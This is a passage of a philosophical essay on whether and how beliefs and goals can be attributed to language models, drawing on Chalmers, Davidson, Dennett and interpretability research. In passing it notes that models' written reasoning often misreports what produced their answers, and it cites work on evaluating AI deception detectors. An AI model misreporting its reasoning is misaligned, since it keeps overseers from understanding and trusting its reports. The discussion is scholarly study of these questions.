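Researchers can also find out what a program would have done in other circumstances, which helps with one of Byrne's objections to Davidson and Dennett. Byrne describes a walker who glimpses a rabbit, thinks "Lo, a rabbit", shows no sign of it and soon forgets. An interpreter who saw only what the walker did would miss this belief. The walker would have told a rabbit hunter about the animal if he had met one, but nobody can replay the walk to check. With a program, researchers can restart a copy from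 the same state and ask it about the rabbit.

Chalmers names several obstacles:

- One common method trains a second program, called a probe, to detect from a model's inner activity whether a certain sentence is true. To train it, researchers need to know the right answers in advance. They know them for the positions of pieces on a game board, but often not for the wider world.
- A separate probe for each sentence can't turn up a thought that nobody expected. Other methods are better at this, but they find concepts more easily than complete thoughts.
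- Most of the methods apply to states like belief, and it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals.
- Models that reason in words before they answer seem to provide their own log, but the words often misreport what led to the answer and leave out a great deal.
- What a thought is about may depend on the system's surroundings as well as its computations.

Chalmers leaves open that some questions about a machine's beliefs have no answer. If a model's answer changes with the wording of a question, he suggests, the model may be in what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls a state of "in-between believing". People can be in such states too. Chalmers also notes that theories on which a state's content depends on how the system uses it often leave many indeterminacies, so philosophers increasingly combine these theories with facts about what normally causes the state.

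### Whether language models have beliefs

Chalmers avoids the question of whether AI systems have minds by allowing "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat could have. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he later described the models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that a quasi-belief is what philosophers like Dennett call a belief, but that Chalmers offers the definition only as a stipulation. Researchers can then discuss what a model quasi-believes without settling the first of the two questions, whether it has a mind, though the second remains as hard as before.

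On Dennett's definition, the first question is largely empirical, and the evidence has changed as models have improved. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares models' behaviour with the beliefs researchers can elicit from them. Early models were not coherent enough for talk of beliefs to be much use, but highly capable models are, and their beliefs predict their behaviour well. The paper explicitly leaves open what would ultimately justify the word "belief". Dennett would say that nothing more is needed, while Davidson would ask about the models' history.

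Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin with the idea that a model, like a photocopier or a printing press, passes on what people have written. They find that much of a model's new text could inherit its meaning from human text. They challenge the idea with cases where a model seems to use a name to refer to something new, since there is no earlier human use to inherit. If the model itself refers, it may need attitudes of its own. They note that for philosophers in Davidson's and Dennett's tradition, patterns in the model's behaviour as a whole could be enough for it to have attitudes, even if no particular inner state corresponded to each belief.

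*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues for the opposite conclusion, that a language model's output has no meaning, because words have meaning only if the speaker has the right kind of intentions and a model can't plausibly have them. On this view, the output only seems meaningful, though people can still learn truths from it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends a position in between, that the output can have meaning and be true or false even though no chain of human communication connects the model's names with the things they refer to. If that is right, the meaning of a model's sentences doesn't show that it has beliefs, and there would be reasons to doubt that it has beliefs even if its sentences have meaning.

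Goldstein and Levinstein examine both the internal representations of language models and their dispositions to act in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. It makes sense to test the two separately, because a system could contain an accurate map of the world and never use it to pursue anything, and the body from Mars behaves like someone with a map but has only a list.

Even people who are happy to attribute beliefs to models find it harder than with animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives two reasons. A few sentences of context can easily change what a model appears to believe, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. Suppose a model says in one conversation that a bridge is safe, and in another, which began like a thriller, that the bridge is about to collapse. An interpreter can treat the model as one subject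 with inconsistent beliefs, as one subject that is acting in the second conversation, or as two subjects. Chalmers favours something like the last option, since he thinks we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a single conversation, rather than to the underlying model or the hardware. The principle of charity can't easily settle this, because it requires a subject to be largely consistent but doesn't determine where one subject ends and another begins.

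### Readings that agree until the next test

Chalmers describes an experiment that illustrates how two readings of a model's inner states can differ. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-J completes the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in". They first scrambled the activity that the words "The Eiffel Tower" produced, so that the model no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activity in one place at a time and noted where this brought back "Paris". Part of a middle layer was especially important. When researchers adjusted that layer to produce "Rome", the model completed the sentence with "Rome" and also produced text advising people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome.

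The researchers may have given the model the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, or they may have changed only what it does after the words "Eiffel Tower". Both readings fit the completed sentence and the travel advice. But when given the reversed prompt "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". This counts against the first reading, though someone could still say that the model has the belief but can't always retrieve it, as people sometimes can't retrieve a name.

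The problem doesn't depend on the size of GPT-J, which is small and old by current standards. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), researchers trained small networks and searched for every explanation of their behaviour that met the usual standards. They found many different parts of a network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of what each part computes. Incompatible explanations met the standards, which included tests of cause and effect inside the network.

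A made-up network shows how this can happen. It has two switches and two internal units, A and B, and should answer 1 when exactly one switch is on. One researcher thinks the network answers 1 when A is on and B is off, and another thinks it answers 1 when A and B differ.

| | Unit A | Unit B | "A on and B off" predicts | "A and B differ" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both switches off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
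| One switch on (two cases) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both switches on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A researcher sets the units directly | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both explanations are right about all four settings of the switches, so no ordinary input could show which is correct. They disagree only about a combination of unit states that the switches never produce. A researcher who forces the units into that combination will learn which explanation is right.

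*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) generalises the point. When several explanations fit the observed data equally well, their claims about unseen data can differ without limit, and the choice between them may depend on the researcher. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in how to carry out such an analysis, and concludes that evidence about a network's circuits doesn't hold up when those choices change.

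These results give reason to doubt that looking inside a machine will automatically single out one interpretation. They are weaker evidence for Davidson's thesis, because explanations that disagree about a new case are only underdetermined by the evidence so far, and a further test can refute one of them. The experiments also concern which computation a network carries out, and even a complete answer would leave open what the network believes.

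### What to report when interpretations differ

If Davidson's thesis is true, anyone reporting a subject's attitudes should distinguish claims that hold on every acceptable interpretation from claims that hold on only some. Byrne suggests that if one acceptable interpretation of a man includes a certain belief and another doesn't, we should say that it is indeterminate whether he has it.

Extending Chalmers's loan example shows what this involves. Suppose a program refuses every applicant from one district, and two logs fit everything it does. In the first log, the program's goal is to avoid bad debts, and it judges that people in the district won't repay. In the second, its goal is to keep loans out of the district, and it judges that people there would repay like anyone else. In practice, a bank could test the program with an applicant whose rich aunt guarantees the loan. But suppose the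 logs could be adjusted to fit the result of that test and every other.

| Claim about the program | First log | Second log |
|---|---|---|
| It will refuse the next applicant from the district | true | true |
| It has some goal that the refusals serve | true | true |
| If it wants only to avoid bad debts, it expects people in the district not to repay | true | true |
| It expects people in the district not to repay | true | false |
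| It wants to keep loans out of the district | false | true |

Someone reporting carefully would assert the first three claims and call the last two indeterminate. The third is easy to overlook. Because a change in the goal requires a change in the judgement, and vice versa, the connection between them is settled even though neither one is.

For the same reason, nobody should combine lines from different logs. A program with the goal from the first log and the judgement from the second would lend to the district. An inspector who used one method to find the program's goals and another to find its beliefs could end up with that combination, even if each method was accurate by its own log's standards.

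Numerical reports of belief need similar care. Given the preferences described earlier, the woman with the umbrella could assign rain any probability between about 17% and 92%. If nothing else narrowed the range, it would be wrong to report her probability as "about half", because many acceptable interpretations put it far from half.

The claim that the program has some goal is determinately true only if every acceptable account attributes goals to it. If an account that mentions only its calculations is just as acceptable, that claim is indeterminate too. Dennett would deny that such an account is as good if it leaves out a pattern that lets us predict what the program will do. Davidson would want to know how the program came to use the word "loan". They disagree about which accounts are acceptable, and we have to settle that before we can tell which claims are indeterminate.
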